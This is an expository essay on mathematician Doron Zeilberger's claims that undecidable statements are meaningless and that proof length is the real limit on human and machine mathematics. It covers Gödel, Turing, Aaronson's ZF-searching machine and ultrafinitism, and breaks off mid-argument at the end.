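# Doron Zeilberger on Gödel, Turing and the limits of machine mathematics

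## What Gödel and Turing proved, and what Zeilberger says about it

Doron Zeilberger, a mathematician at Rutgers University, thinks that computers will take over mathematics and that the impossibility theorems of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing don't prevent this. In his view, statements that nobody can decide are meaningless, and the real limit on humans and machines is that most meaningful statements have proofs too long for either to complete.

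Zeilberger works in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging finite collections. According to the biographical note accompanying *Ultrafinitism* (2026), an interview with him on the website Rorotoko, he was the first to prove the alternating sign matrix conjecture, a formula that counts certain square grids of 0s, 1s and −1s. With Herbert Wilf he developed WZ theory, which lets a computer prove a large class of identities about sums. He lists his computer as a co-author on his papers, under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad. He is also an ultrafinitist, which means he believes that mathematics contains no infinite objects and distrusts numbers too large for anyone to construct in practice. According to Quanta Magazine's *What Can We Gain by Losing Infinity?* (2026), most mathematicians would say that Zeilberger is talking nonsense. He makes most of his case about Gödel and Turing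 in the numbered essays on his website, which he calls Opinions.

### The incompleteness theorems

In the 1920s David Hilbert hoped to find axioms from which mathematicians could prove or disprove any mathematical claim. He wanted what is now called a formal system, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference whose proofs a computer can check. The standard example is ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* defines a system as complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation.

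Gödel published two theorems in 1931 that ended Hilbert's hope. Let F be a formal system that is consistent and can prove a certain modest amount of arithmetic. Then:

1. There is a statement in the language of F that F can neither prove nor disprove.
2. F cannot prove the statement that expresses F's own consistency.

Gödel's theorem needs all of its hypotheses. The system must be consistent, because an inconsistent system proves every statement and so is complete but useless. A computer must also be able to recognise the axioms. Ted Sider, a philosopher, notes in his lectures on the theorem that this rules out taking all the true sentences of arithmetic as axioms, which would otherwise give a complete system. Finally, the system must include enough arithmetic. Paulson (2021), in *Do Gödel's incompleteness theorems matter?*, gives Euclidean plane geometry as a contrast. It is complete in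 Alfred Tarski's axioms, and an algorithm settles every question in it, though the algorithm's running time grows faster than exponentially.

Gödel's original proof used an arithmetic statement that encodes the claim that F cannot prove it. If F is consistent, F cannot prove the statement, so the statement is true of the ordinary whole numbers. This is the source of the slogan that some statements are "true but unprovable", which Zeilberger rejects outright.

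Gödel could extend both theorems to every consistent system containing enough arithmetic only after Turing's work provided an adequate definition of a formal system. In a 1963 note, reproduced in Sieg's *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)* (2020), Gödel credited Turing's work with this definition, which he called "precise and unquestionably adequate".

### The halting problem

Turing's idealised computer, now called a Turing machine, follows a finite table of rules and reads and writes symbols on a tape that never runs out. The halting problem is to decide whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. Turing's theorem, in its usual modern form, is that no single program does this correctly for every program and input.

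The proof takes three steps.

1. Suppose there is such a program, H. Given any program P and any input x, H always reports, correctly, whether P stops on x.
2. Use H to build another program, D. Given a program P, D runs H to find out whether P stops when its input is its own text. If H reports that P stops, D goes into an endless loop. If H reports that P runs forever, D stops.
3. Now run D on its own text. If D stops, H must have reported that D runs forever, and H was wrong. If D runs forever, H must have reported that D stops, and H was wrong again. So H cannot exist.

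This result also depends on strict conditions. H must always give an answer. The task is much easier for a program that doesn't have to, because it can run P and report if P stops. The tape must also be unlimited. A machine with a fixed amount of memory has only finitely many configurations, so a larger machine could monitor it until it either stops or repeats a configuration, which means it will loop forever. In *Opinion 125*, Zeilberger (2012) objects specifically to this assumption of an infinite tape.

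Incompleteness follows from the halting theorem with little extra work. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin described the key step in an interview, Mind Matters' *Why the Unknowable Number Exists But Is Uncomputable* (2021). A computer can check proofs, so it can run through all possible proofs, keep the correct ones and list every theorem. Suppose that F correctly settled every statement of the form "P stops on x". Then we could find out whether P stops on x by listing the theorems of F until either the statement or its negation appeared. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So F either leaves some such statement open or settles one incorrectly.

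This version assumes that F proves no falsehoods about programs, which is more than consistency. A small change to the construction gets by on less. Let E be a program that, given P, searches the theorems of F for the statement "P never stops on its own text", and stops if it finds it. Run E on its own text. If E stopped, F would have proved that E never stops. But a run that stops is a finite calculation, and F has enough arithmetic to reproduce it, so F would also prove that E does stop. F would then be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, E runs forever and F cannot prove that it does. (A consistent F might still prove the false claim that E stops. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a modified statement that F, if it is consistent, can neither prove nor disprove.)

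The second theorem follows from the argument in the last paragraph. If F includes enough arithmetic, it can carry out that argument itself and so prove "if F is consistent, E runs forever". If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove that E runs forever, which it cannot do.

In 2012, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a concrete case, a machine M that lists all the proofs of ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice) and halts only if it finds a proof of 0=1. M never halts exactly when ZF is consistent, so ZF, if it is consistent, cannot prove that M never halts. Aaronson offered M as an objection to Zeilberger, and Zeilberger (2016) quoted the objection in *Opinion 155* in order to reject it.

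### Two meanings of "undecidable"

Mathematicians call both single statements and whole problems "undecidable", and it's easy to confuse the two meanings.

A single statement is undecidable in a formal system if the system can neither prove nor disprove it. A less ambiguous word for this is "independent". The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Gödel showed in 1940 that the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) cannot refute it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they cannot prove it (Granville 2023, *Accepted Proofs*). Independence is always relative to a system. Adding the continuum hypothesis to ZFC as an axiom, for example, gives a system that proves it in one line.

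In the other usage, a problem is an infinite family of yes-or-no questions, and it is undecidable if no single algorithm answers all of them correctly. The halting problem is undecidable, and so is Hilbert's tenth problem, which was to find a procedure for telling whether a Diophantine equation (a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients) has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, proved that there is no such procedure. Many individual equations are still easy. In *What is Mathematics and What Should it Be?*, Zeilberger (2017) mentions x² − 2y² = 1, which has infinitely many solutions (including x = 3, y = 2 and x = 17, y = 12), and x² − 2y² = 0, which has none apart from x = y = 0.

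A single yes-or-no question cannot be undecidable in this algorithmic sense, because either a program that prints "yes" and stops or one that prints "no" and stops answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which.

Still, the two notions are connected. If a problem is undecidable, any formal system that proves only truths must leave infinitely many instances of the problem open. If it left only finitely many open, a program could solve the problem by storing those answers in a table and finding the rest by listing the system's proofs. But the independence of a statement, such as the continuum hypothesis, does not by itself produce a problem that algorithms cannot solve.

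### Do the theorems limit machines in particular?

Neither theorem mentions human beings. But a machine that derives theorems by fixed rules amounts to a formal system, so there is a Gödel statement it cannot prove. A human reader of Gödel's paper, however, seems able to see that the statement is true. Many people, including Gödel, have taken this to suggest that human mathematicians can do something machines can't. Sieg reports that by 1939 Gödel was claiming that machines could never replace mathematicians.

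In a 1951 lecture Gödel was more careful. He argued, in the logician Roman Kossak's summary, that either no algorithm can capture the human mathematical mind or there are absolutely undecidable problems. He believed both claims but saw no way to prove either rigorously. John Lucas in the 1960s and the physicist Roger Penrose in the 1990s argued for the first.

In outline, they suppose that some machine F proves exactly what human mathematicians can prove. A mathematician who studies F recognises that F is consistent, and therefore that F's Gödel statement is true. F cannot prove that statement, so the mathematician has established something F cannot, which contradicts the supposition. The same reasoning applies to any other machine, so they conclude that no machine matches the human mind.

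The second sentence of that outline is the problem, because Gödel's reasoning proves only a conditional, "if F is consistent, its Gödel statement is true", and F can prove this conditional too. To remove the "if", the mathematician has to know that a system as powerful as the whole of human mathematics contains no contradiction. History gives reason for doubt, since Gottlob Frege built a foundation for mathematics in good faith and Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it. If mathematicians are nevertheless entitled to trust F without proof, a programmer can give a second machine "F is consistent" as an additional axiom, and it will prove F's Gödel statement as well. Paulson likewise points out that, in practice, proof software can use such added axioms like any others.

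Turing did not claim that a single formal system could capture everything mathematicians do. Sieg reads him as accepting that getting beyond any particular system takes non-mechanical steps of intuition. On this reading, Gödel was wrong to accuse Turing of trying to prove that all mental procedures are mechanical.

The number theorist Andrew Granville draws a very different conclusion from the same mathematics. In *Proof in the Time of Machines*, Granville (2023) starts from the Church–Turing thesis, the working hypothesis that all sensible systems of computation can calculate the same things. He reasons that computers and humans can therefore imitate each other, and that "our fundamental limitations are the same". By his account, some eminent mathematicians, including the Fields medallists William Thurston and Vladimir Voevodsky, have suggested that suitable computer programs might somehow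 evade Gödel's theorems. Granville replies that there is no "end-run" around the theorems, because a new way of calculating cannot calculate anything that the old ways could not in principle.

Granville is right that a person can imitate a computer, since anyone with enough paper and patience can carry out the steps of any program. His claim that a computer can imitate a human mathematician assumes that mathematical thought is a kind of computation, which Lucas and Penrose deny. Penrose (2012), in *Foreword to A Computable Universe*, accepts the Church–Turing thesis as an account of what "computable" means, but treats whether the universe, including brains, works that way as a separate question. So Granville has not refuted Penrose. But anyone who uses Gödel's theorem to argue that machines cannot replace human mathematicians has to find a human ability that no machine could have, and the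 theorem alone does not provide one.

Shared limits would be enough for Zeilberger's forecast about computers, because a statement out of reach for both humans and computers gives human mathematicians no work that a computer couldn't do. Cohen, who completed the most famous independence proof, apparently saw no obstacle here. *The "Artificial Mathematician" Objection* (Delarivière and Van Kerkhove, 2017) reports the mathematician Reuben Hersh's story that Cohen once predicted to him that computers would replace mathematicians. But Zeilberger goes much further than Granville and denies that Gödel and Turing found any truths out of reach.

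### The essays, and a misleading summary

He has argued this in short, polemical pieces over two decades. Opinion 66 (2005) followed a seminar talk by Chaitin. Opinion 125 is dated 23 June 2012, Turing's hundredth birthday, and Opinion 155 (October 2016) is a reply to Aaronson. Opinion 189 (2024) is addressed to Granville and others, and Opinion 196 is dated 15 June 2026. When the Rorotoko interviewer asked him that month to pick one Opinion for readers, he chose Opinion 125.

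Zeilberger makes two separate claims in these essays. In Opinions 125 and 155 he claims that independent statements have no content, so nobody loses anything by failing to prove them. In Opinions 66, 189 and 196 he claims that even among meaningful statements, the interesting ones have proofs too long for any human or computer ever to finish. A reader can accept either claim and reject the other. For example, someone who agrees with Aaronson that "M never halts" is perfectly meaningful may still think that the length of proofs is what stops mathematicians in practice. The paraphrase that Gödel and Turing are "irrelevant to practical mathematics" merges the two claims. It is also hard to reconcile with Opinion 66, where Zeilberger called Chaitin's view that incompleteness is everywhere in mathematics "obviously correct" and complained only that there was a more prosaic way to reach the same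 conclusion.

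## The claim that undecidable statements have no meaning

In Opinion 125 Zeilberger calls the idea of true but unprovable statements "rubbish" and draws a different conclusion from Gödel's and Turing's theorems. His argument is short:

1. A meaningful statement has a proof if it is true and a disproof if it is false.
2. Gödel and Turing showed that some statements have neither.
3. So those statements never had a meaning, although mathematicians believed they did.

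The conclusion follows, and for any particular formal system nobody disputes step 2, so the argument depends on whether step 1 is true. The theorems don't settle that. They show only that step 1 conflicts with the assumption that every grammatical statement of arithmetic means something. Most mathematicians keep that assumption and reject step 1, while Zeilberger does the reverse.

Zeilberger considers undecidable statements meaningless because they depend on infinity. The claim that a program never halts covers infinitely many steps, and in his view there are not infinitely many numbers for the claim to be about. He accepts the reasoning in Turing's proof. Zeilberger (1998) published a two-minute version of it, written for the algebra software Maple, and recommended it as acceptable to finitists like himself.

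### Halting with a limited memory

Opinion 125 proposes replacing the halting problem with the question of whether a machine with M memory cells, where M is finite, halts in fewer than N steps. For any particular N, running the machine for N steps gives the answer. Because the memory is finite, there is also a value of N beyond which there is no point in waiting.

Take a machine with q states whose cells each hold a 0 or a 1. A complete description of it at any moment consists of its state (q possibilities), the position of its reading head (M possibilities) and the contents of its cells (2^M possibilities). It therefore has at most q·M·2^M configurations. If it makes that many steps without halting, it has repeated a configuration and will loop forever. (If the head tries to leave the tape, count that as halting.)

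With 5 states and 10 cells, the limit is 5 × 10 × 1,024 = 51,200 steps, which a laptop can run almost instantly. With 5 states and 300 cells, the limit is about 3 × 10^93 steps. A computer performing a billion billion steps a second would need about 10^68 years to run them, even though 300 cells hold less than 40 bytes, roughly half a line of text. So the bounded question is decidable in principle, but running the machine is often not a practical way to answer it. Reasoning about the machine can be much quicker. For example, a machine that counts in binary through every pattern of its 300 cells takes more than 2^300 steps, but it's easy to see that it will stop.

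Zeilberger also allows M to remain a symbol that stands for any finite size, which brings undecidability back. The set theorist Joel David Hamkins gives the argument in *A potentialist conception of ultrafinitism* (2025), where he discusses number systems that stop at some largest number n. He observes that a machine runs forever exactly when it fails to halt in every one of these systems. If a computer could list axioms that imply everything true in all of them, a search through proofs like the one Chaitin described would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

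So any sound rules we adopt for reasoning about an unspecified bound will fail to identify some machines that never halt. Zeilberger can reply that the statements about those machines have no meaning, but that would assume what he set out to show. Limiting the memory removes undecidability only if M is a definite number.

Turing's theorem about unlimited memory is also useful to people whose computers are finite. *Coping with Undecidability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes Zeilberger's point as appealing because every real computer has limited memory. A commenter answered that it helps to know when no finite amount of resources will solve a problem, because you can then stop working on it. The poster came to agree.

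### Proofs with a symbolic n

If statements about all numbers are suspect, much of ordinary mathematics seems to be suspect too, including n+1 = 1+n. In Opinion 155, Zeilberger accepts that even this equation is "a priori meaningless" when asserted of every natural number, but says it can become meaningful "a posteriori", once someone proves it for symbolic n. He says the same of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2.

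The usual definition of addition has two rules: a+0 = a, and a+(b+1) = (a+b)+1. When n = 0, both sides of the equation 1+n = n+1 equal 1. Now suppose the equation holds for some n. Then 1+(n+1) = (1+n)+1 = (n+1)+1, which is the same equation for the next number. The calculation takes a few lines and treats n as a symbol throughout. A conventional mathematician would accept it as it stands and add that the equation had a meaning before anyone did the calculation.

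A less obvious example is the identity that the binomial coefficients C(n,0), C(n,1), …, C(n,n) add up to 2^n. Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k objects from n. For n = 3 the sum is 1+3+3+1 = 8. Zeilberger (1998), in *WZ Theory, Chapter II*, uses this identity to show what his computer can do. The proof starts by dividing by 2^n, so that the claim becomes that certain fractions always add up to 1. Let

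F(n,k) = C(n,k)/2^n and G(n,k) = −C(n,k−1)/2^(n+1),

where C(n,k) counts as zero if k is negative or larger than n. The proof then needs one equation:

F(n+1,k) − F(n,k) = G(n,k+1) − G(n,k).

The equation follows from Pascal's rule, C(n+1,k) = C(n,k) + C(n,k−1). The left side is [C(n,k) + C(n,k−1) − 2C(n,k)]/2^(n+1), which simplifies to [C(n,k−1) − C(n,k)]/2^(n+1). The right side is the same expression.

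When we add up the equation over all k, every value of G on the right except the two at the ends appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so cancels. The two end values are zero, so the fractions for n+1 have the same total as the fractions for n. For n = 0 the only fraction is 1/1, so the total is 1 for every n.

The computer finds G by an algorithm and needs to print only the ratio G/F, which here is k/(2(k−n−1)). (The published lecture swaps n and k in the denominator.) Anyone can rebuild G from this ratio and check the equation. Zeilberger was answering the science writer Simon Singh, who had said that computers could prove a certain conjecture only one case at a time and that it took a human genius to prove them all.

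The example refutes Singh, since a machine produced a finite proof that covers every n. It gives much less support to the claim that undecidable statements have no meaning. Someone who understands C(n,k) and 2^n can, without having seen a proof, test the identity at n = 3 or n = 50 and say what a counterexample would look like.

### Aaronson's machine

Three days after Opinion 125 appeared, Aaronson answered it on his blog, using the machine M from the previous section, which searches ZF for a contradiction. From here on, M refers to this machine, not a number of cells. In the reply, which Zeilberger reprints in Opinion 155, Aaronson calls "M never halts" perfectly meaningful, although ZF cannot prove it if ZF is consistent. The statement makes a prediction about an actual program, and running the program could falsify it. He contrasts it with "M tastes like chicken", his example of a truly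 meaningless statement. He says that putting the two in one category twists language for the sake of an ideology, and that if mathematicians adopted Zeilberger's usage, they would immediately need a way to distinguish the two kinds of "meaningless".

Zeilberger ignored this for four years. Then he read a magazine column about Aaronson's work with Adam Yedidia, *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016), and found that even a writer he admired still took undecidability to mean "true but unprovable". In his reply he says that statements like "M never halts" are worse than the one about chicken, because people brought up on infinity can't see that they are meaningless. A "quick dictionary", he says, turns talk of undecidability into statements that are meaningful but uninteresting. He grants that Gödel and Turing proved something seminal, but only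 in the way that the proof that √2 is irrational was seminal. It was a negative result, and their followers misread it. (He dismissed research on Busy Beaver numbers in the same essay, and Nicholas Drozd later wrote to him in its defence.)

None of this deals with Aaronson's point about prediction. "M never halts" is the claim that M has not halted after n steps, for every n. Each instance, such as "M has not halted after a million steps", is a bounded question of the kind Opinion 125 recommends. If ZF is consistent, every instance is true and ZF can prove it by working through the steps, but ZF cannot prove the claim for symbolic n. The general claim is therefore still meaningless under the rule in Opinion 155, even though each instance has a meaning and a proof.

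Zeilberger has a better answer than the one he gave. He thinks the physical universe is finite, and if so, there is some number of steps that no computer will exceed. "M will not halt within that many steps" is a finite statement, and it covers every prediction that anyone could test. (Its proof might be far too long to write out, but that is a separate complaint of his.) On this view, Aaronson is right that there is a prediction, but the word "never" adds nothing to it.

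This position is defensible, but it is very different from saying that the original sentence had no content. Zeilberger's reply also confirms Aaronson's prediction about language. To defend himself, he has to distinguish the way "M never halts" is meaningless from the way the chicken sentence is, and then distinguish a priori meaninglessness from a posteriori meaning.

### Provable from which axioms?

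Zeilberger says "provable" without saying in which system, but whether "M never halts" is meaningful depends on the system. If we add to ZF the axiom that ZF is consistent, the new system proves in a line or two that M never halts. The statement is therefore meaningless if meaning requires a proof or disproof in ZF, but meaningful and true if a proof in the larger system counts. Yet M is the same program, and does the same thing when run, whichever system we choose.

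Requiring that some consistent system settle the statement is not enough either. If ZF is consistent, it stays consistent when we add the false axiom that ZF is inconsistent, because otherwise ZF could prove its own consistency. That system proves that M does halt. So one consistent system proves "M never halts" and another disproves it, and we need a further reason to prefer the first. The obvious reason is that the first is right about what M does, but saying so already treats the statement as meaningful.

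Perhaps Zeilberger could accept only systems built up by adding consistency axioms. Aaronson (2011), in *Archive for June, 2011*, starts with a system F and adds the axiom that F is consistent. A machine that searches the enlarged system for a contradiction runs forever, but the enlarged system cannot prove this. He then adds an axiom that the enlarged system is consistent, and repeats the process. A system containing all of these axioms follows the finite stages, and the next system adds the axiom that this one is consistent.

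Turing studied these towers in his doctoral thesis, which Opinion 125 dismisses as "utter nonsense". He proved that for every machine that runs forever, some version of the tower proves that it does, one stage past the first infinite stage. If this counted as provability, every true statement of the form "this machine never halts" would be meaningful by Zeilberger's test. The false ones are meaningful too, because a run that halts refutes them, so no halting statement would be meaningless.

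But Turing's result depends on a trick, and Aaronson himself calls it disappointing. Given a machine T, Turing writes the program that lists the axioms so that, if T ever halts, the list will include an axiom asserting that the system being listed is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, such a system is inconsistent. So anyone who assumes that the system is consistent can deduce that T never halts. That assumption is safe only if T runs forever, which is what we wanted to find out. The trick also works only for statements as simple in form as "T never halts". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory*, even towers built with a stronger principle than consistency leave unproved some true statement of the form "for every x there is a y".

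Zeilberger would presumably reject the towers anyway, since they pass through an infinite stage. That leaves him with either one fixed system or whatever mathematicians accept at the time. Either choice makes the meaning of a sentence about a program depend on something that has no effect on the program.

### Statements before anyone has settled them

Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s. Read literally, Opinion 155 implies that the statement had no meaning until he proved it. This is hard to believe, because he had to understand the statement to know what he was trying to prove. Zeilberger has spent time on unproved statements himself. In the 1998 lecture he describes a conjecture of Mark Haiman's that had been driving Zeilberger "up the wall" for five years. It gives a formula for the dimension of a certain algebraic structure for each n, and software had confirmed it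 for n = 1 to 7.

On a milder reading of Opinion 125, a statement has meaning if a proof or disproof exists, even before anyone finds it. A conjecture can then be meaningful while people work on it, although nobody can yet be sure that it is.

Zeilberger's account still has a difficulty with statements that the axioms can neither prove nor refute. Suppose that someone in 1980 had shown that Fermat's Last Theorem was such a statement for the standard axioms. Any counterexample would consist of four particular numbers, and checking them is a finite calculation that the axioms can reproduce. A counterexample would therefore give a refutation, which that person had shown to be impossible. So there are no counterexamples, and every computer search for one will fail. On Zeilberger's account, this person would have shown that the theorem is meaningless, even though the same result implies that what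 the theorem predicts about numbers is correct.

The argument works for any universal statement whose individual cases a computer can check, such as "M never halts". It doesn't work for the continuum hypothesis, because that concerns infinite sets of real numbers and no calculation could produce a counterexample. Someone can reasonably doubt that the continuum hypothesis has a definite meaning and still think that every program either halts or doesn't. Zeilberger's claim is much more plausible for the continuum hypothesis than for statements about halting, but his essays treat them alike.

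### Ultrafinitism and its critics

Zeilberger needs ultrafinitism to treat them alike. Constructivists, who accept a mathematical object only if there is a method for constructing it, also distrust much of the theory of infinite sets, but they still allow statements about every natural number. In *Opinion 160*, Zeilberger (2017) likens their dispute with conventional mathematicians to Martin Luther's criticism of Thomas Aquinas, which is of little interest to someone outside the church.

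His alternative is to make everything discrete. Conventional calculus finds the derivative of x² by letting a distance h shrink to zero. Zeilberger keeps h as a tiny fixed distance, the smallest there is, and gets ((x+h)² − x²)/h = 2x + h. For practical purposes, one can then replace h by 0. In Opinion 160 he sets h = 1/p, where p is the "largest prime". Nobody can know the value of p, so it stays a symbol. Some textbook theorems become false. For example, a continuous function that is negative at one point and positive at another need not be zero anywhere between them, because it can change sign between neighbouring grid points.

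Readers, including Aaronson, have wondered whether Zeilberger means it. When someone on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics asked if one of his attacks on infinity was ironic or serious, Harris (2005), in *Latest from Doron Zeilberger*, answered that the questioner had forgotten "sarcastic". In *God May or May Not Exist, Infinity May or May Not Exist*, Zeilberger recalls that he was invited onto a BBC documentary mainly for comic relief, but insists that he "really meant" what he said there. Some readers take him at his word, and *A Finitist's Manifesto* (2020) calls his version of ultrafinitism compelling.

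The usual challenge to ultrafinitists is to say where the numbers stop. The logician Harvey Friedman put it to Alexander Esenin-Volpin, a founder of the movement, by asking whether 2^1 was real, then 2^2, and so on towards 2^100. Esenin-Volpin said yes each time but took longer and longer to answer, so Friedman could never have reached 2^100.

Hamkins makes a more exact objection to Zeilberger's own proposal of a largest number, which is that any particular cut-off is arbitrary. Suppose that the numbers stop at 100. The digits 0 to 9 and all their sums and products are then available. With these alone, someone can do school arithmetic on five-digit strings, and so calculate up to 99,999. The same construction works for any largest number that isn't tiny, so there is no reason to stop at that number. An ultrafinitist could answer that longer strings use up more paper and time, but that would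 make the limit a fact about resources rather than about numbers.

Hamkins thinks ultrafinitism's main weakness is that it lacks a clear formal theory. Some ultrafinitists propose axioms on which 0 is "feasible", n+1 is feasible whenever n is, and 2^100 is not. In ordinary logic these contradict each other, since applying the second axiom 2^100 times makes 2^100 feasible. Ultrafinitists answer that nobody could write out such a proof. Hamkins objects that this is circular, because we have to accept ultrafinitism about proofs before we can understand the ultrafinitist theory of numbers. He concedes that conventional logic has the same problem, because it takes for granted expressions like 1+1+…+1 with 2^100 ones, which nobody could write out either. He calls the dispute on this point a standstill.

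In April 2026 he told Quanta Magazine that ultrafinitists need to turn what sounds like "bluster" into an official theory. Justin Clarke-Doane, a philosopher at Columbia University who organised a conference on ultrafinitism in 2025, was more sympathetic. He doubts that mathematicians have good arguments against ultrafinitism and thinks they dismiss it because building such a theory looks hopeless.

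To apply step 1 of Zeilberger's argument about meaning, we have to know what counts as a proof. An agreed ultrafinitist system would at least settle that, but there isn't one, and Zeilberger isn't trying to build it. He prefers to rewrite existing mathematics, such as calculus, without infinity, one piece at a time.

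## The claim that proof length is the real limit

Gregory Chaitin holds that incompleteness is everywhere in mathematics, not just in statements that logicians build for the purpose. His evidence is a number he calls Ω, the probability that a program stops if coin tosses choose its bits. Chaitin (2002), in *Meta-Mathematics and the Foundations of Mathematics*, defines it as a sum to which each halting program of K bits contributes 1/2^K. (Every program has to mark its own end, which keeps the total below 1.)

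Anyone who knew the first N binary digits of Ω could, in principle, work out which programs of up to N bits stop. They would run all programs side by side and add up the contributions of those that stop until the total agreed with the known digits. Any program of N bits or fewer still running at that point would never stop, because its contribution would make the total too large.

Chaitin shows that if an N-bit program can list all of a formal system's theorems, and the system proves nothing false about Ω, then the system can settle at most N + 15,328 of Ω's digits. He says the digits are true "for no reason", and he wants mathematicians to sometimes add axioms because experience supports them, as physicists do. His example is P ≠ NP, the conjecture that computers cannot quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.

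Chaitin proved a theorem about the digits of Ω and extrapolated from it to the rest of mathematics. In Opinion 66, Zeilberger accepted this broader view as "obviously correct" but thought that intractability was enough to reach it, without Ω, halting or Gödel. An intractable problem can be solved in principle but needs more time or memory than anyone could have.

"Obviously correct" conflicts with what he wrote later. Chaitin's digits are truths without proofs, and by 2012 Zeilberger was calling the idea of such truths rubbish. Perhaps in 2005 he was endorsing Chaitin's advice to stop insisting on proof, but not the reason for it. In any case, his own claim about long proofs can't rely on Ω.

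### Trivial, semi-trivial and non-trivial

In Opinion 66, Zeilberger calls a problem trivial if a human can solve it, semi-trivial if a computer can but a human can't, and non-trivial if neither can. His semi-trivial example is the four-colour theorem (four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ), whose proof has too many cases for a person to check. In the later Opinion 196, he calls that theorem trivial too, though "a bit less so" than Fermat's Last Theorem.

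The scale is partly a joke about mathematicians who look down on problems they can't solve. But it also makes one of his main claims true by definition. If "trivial" means "fully provable by someone", then nobody will ever fully prove a non-trivial statement, however clever computers become. The claim becomes a prediction only if we pick out the deep statements in advance.

In *Theorems for a Price* (1993), Zeilberger listed ten identities and called them all trivial except possibly the last two, one of which was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. In *Opinion 94* (2009), he argued that only a relaxed standard of rigour gave a reasonable chance of seeing the hypothesis proved in our lifetime. This prediction is testable because it concerns a particular statement, and a rigorous proof within that time would count against it.

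Zeilberger still sees a role for proofs. He thinks human mathematicians unknowingly try increasingly complex forms of argument and give up after the first two or three. He wants to take the proofs of Gauss, Wiles and others, extract the general form of solution behind each (he calls this an ansatz), and have a computer try the larger cases.

For example, suppose we want a formula for 1² + 2² + … + n² and guess that it is a polynomial. Going from n−1 to n must increase it by n². A polynomial of degree 2, an² + bn + c, increases by 2an − a + b, which has no n² term, so degree 2 fails. A polynomial of degree 3, an³ + bn² + cn + d, increases by

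3an² + (2b − 3a)n + (a − b + c).

This equals n² if a = 1/3, b = 1/2 and c = 1/6. The sum is zero when n = 0, so d = 0. The computer finds the formula and proves it for every n by solving a few linear equations. The WZ proofs come from a more elaborate ansatz of the same sort.

The work such searches require can grow very quickly. If each extra unit of complexity doubles the work, a computer a million times faster than a person gets only about 20 units further, since 2^20 is about a million. This is the strongest argument for Zeilberger's view that computers will not get far beyond us.

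The claim assumes that finding proofs takes exponential time. Zeilberger supports this with the sentence "All non-trivial math problems are NP hard", which is rhetoric. A family of questions is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions computers can quickly check. A single question can't be NP-hard or undecidable, because a program that just prints the right answer solves it.

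Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is NP-hard. But nobody has proved that this takes exponential time, since that would settle P versus NP, and many individual cases can be easy even when the general problem is hard. A short proof can also be hard to find, so search can be an obstacle separate from length. *Zeilberger on why P differs from NP* (2006), a blog post answering another of Zeilberger's Opinions, accepts his view that algorithms will eventually surpass human creativity, but argues that creating something good seems to take much more effort than appreciating it, for algorithms as well as humans.

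### What Gödel proved about long proofs

Zeilberger relied on rhetoric in Opinion 66, but in Opinion 189 he cites a theorem. According to him, Gödel proved that most short decidable statements "have very long proofs", and this is "much more significant" than undecidability. When Lorenzo Sauras asked him for the reference, he didn't have one. Sauras then asked his doctoral supervisor, Matthias Baaz, and Zeilberger added Baaz's answer to the page in December 2024. Baaz pointed to one of Gödel's short papers and to statements of the form "no contradiction has a proof of length n". He wrote that these statements grow linearly with n, while their shortest proofs grow much more.

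Gödel's 1936 paper is about how much a stronger system can shorten proofs. Buss, in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, states its claim for a sequence of systems of arithmetic, each with one more level of sets than the last. For any computable function f, some theorems have a proof of length n in the next system up but none of length f(n) or less in the original. Gödel never published a proof of this. Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave the first publicly known proof for length counted in steps.

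The bounds for Baaz's statements came later. Con(n) is the statement that no proof of length n in a consistent system F ends in a contradiction. Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that F's shortest proof of Con(n) has length at least n^ε for some fixed ε > 0, according to Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016). The length is also at most some polynomial in n. For proof systems with a rule for naming an object once we know it exists, the lower bound improves to n/(log n)², up to a constant factor.

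These proofs are long compared with Con(n) only because we can write n in binary, which takes about log₂ n digits. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) points out that the lower bound is then exponential in the length of the statement. If n is 10^100, it has 333 binary digits, and the better bound means a proof needs at least roughly 10^95 symbols, ignoring the constant. If the length of Con(n) grew linearly with n, as in Baaz's message, neither lower bound would show that the proof is even as long as the statement.

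Strengthening F with the axiom that F is consistent makes the proofs short again. Con(n) then follows by substituting n into the general statement, and the proof is only about as long as n written in binary. So the length of a proof depends on the choice of axioms, just as provability does. Zeilberger can't easily accept the axiom that would shorten the proof by 10^95 symbols, because it is the same kind of statement as "M never halts", which he considers meaningless.

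*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes an imaginary person in a similar position, Ulphia, who finds meaning only in finite claims such as Con(n). Suppose she trusts only a system weaker than the one whose consistency is in question. Pudlák and others conjecture that proofs of Con(n) in such a system grow in length faster than any polynomial in n. In that case, any proof she accepts will rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof, and it might not persuade her to stop looking for a contradiction. Pudlák warns that proving the conjecture must be extremely difficult, because it implies P ≠ NP.

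### Some theorems, not most

There is a more general result about proof length, and we can derive it from the halting theorem.

1. Suppose there is a computable function f such that every theorem of F with n symbols has a proof of at most f(n) symbols.
2. Given any statement, count its symbols, compute f(n) and check every string up to that length. If one of the strings is a proof of the statement, the statement is a theorem. If none is, it is not.
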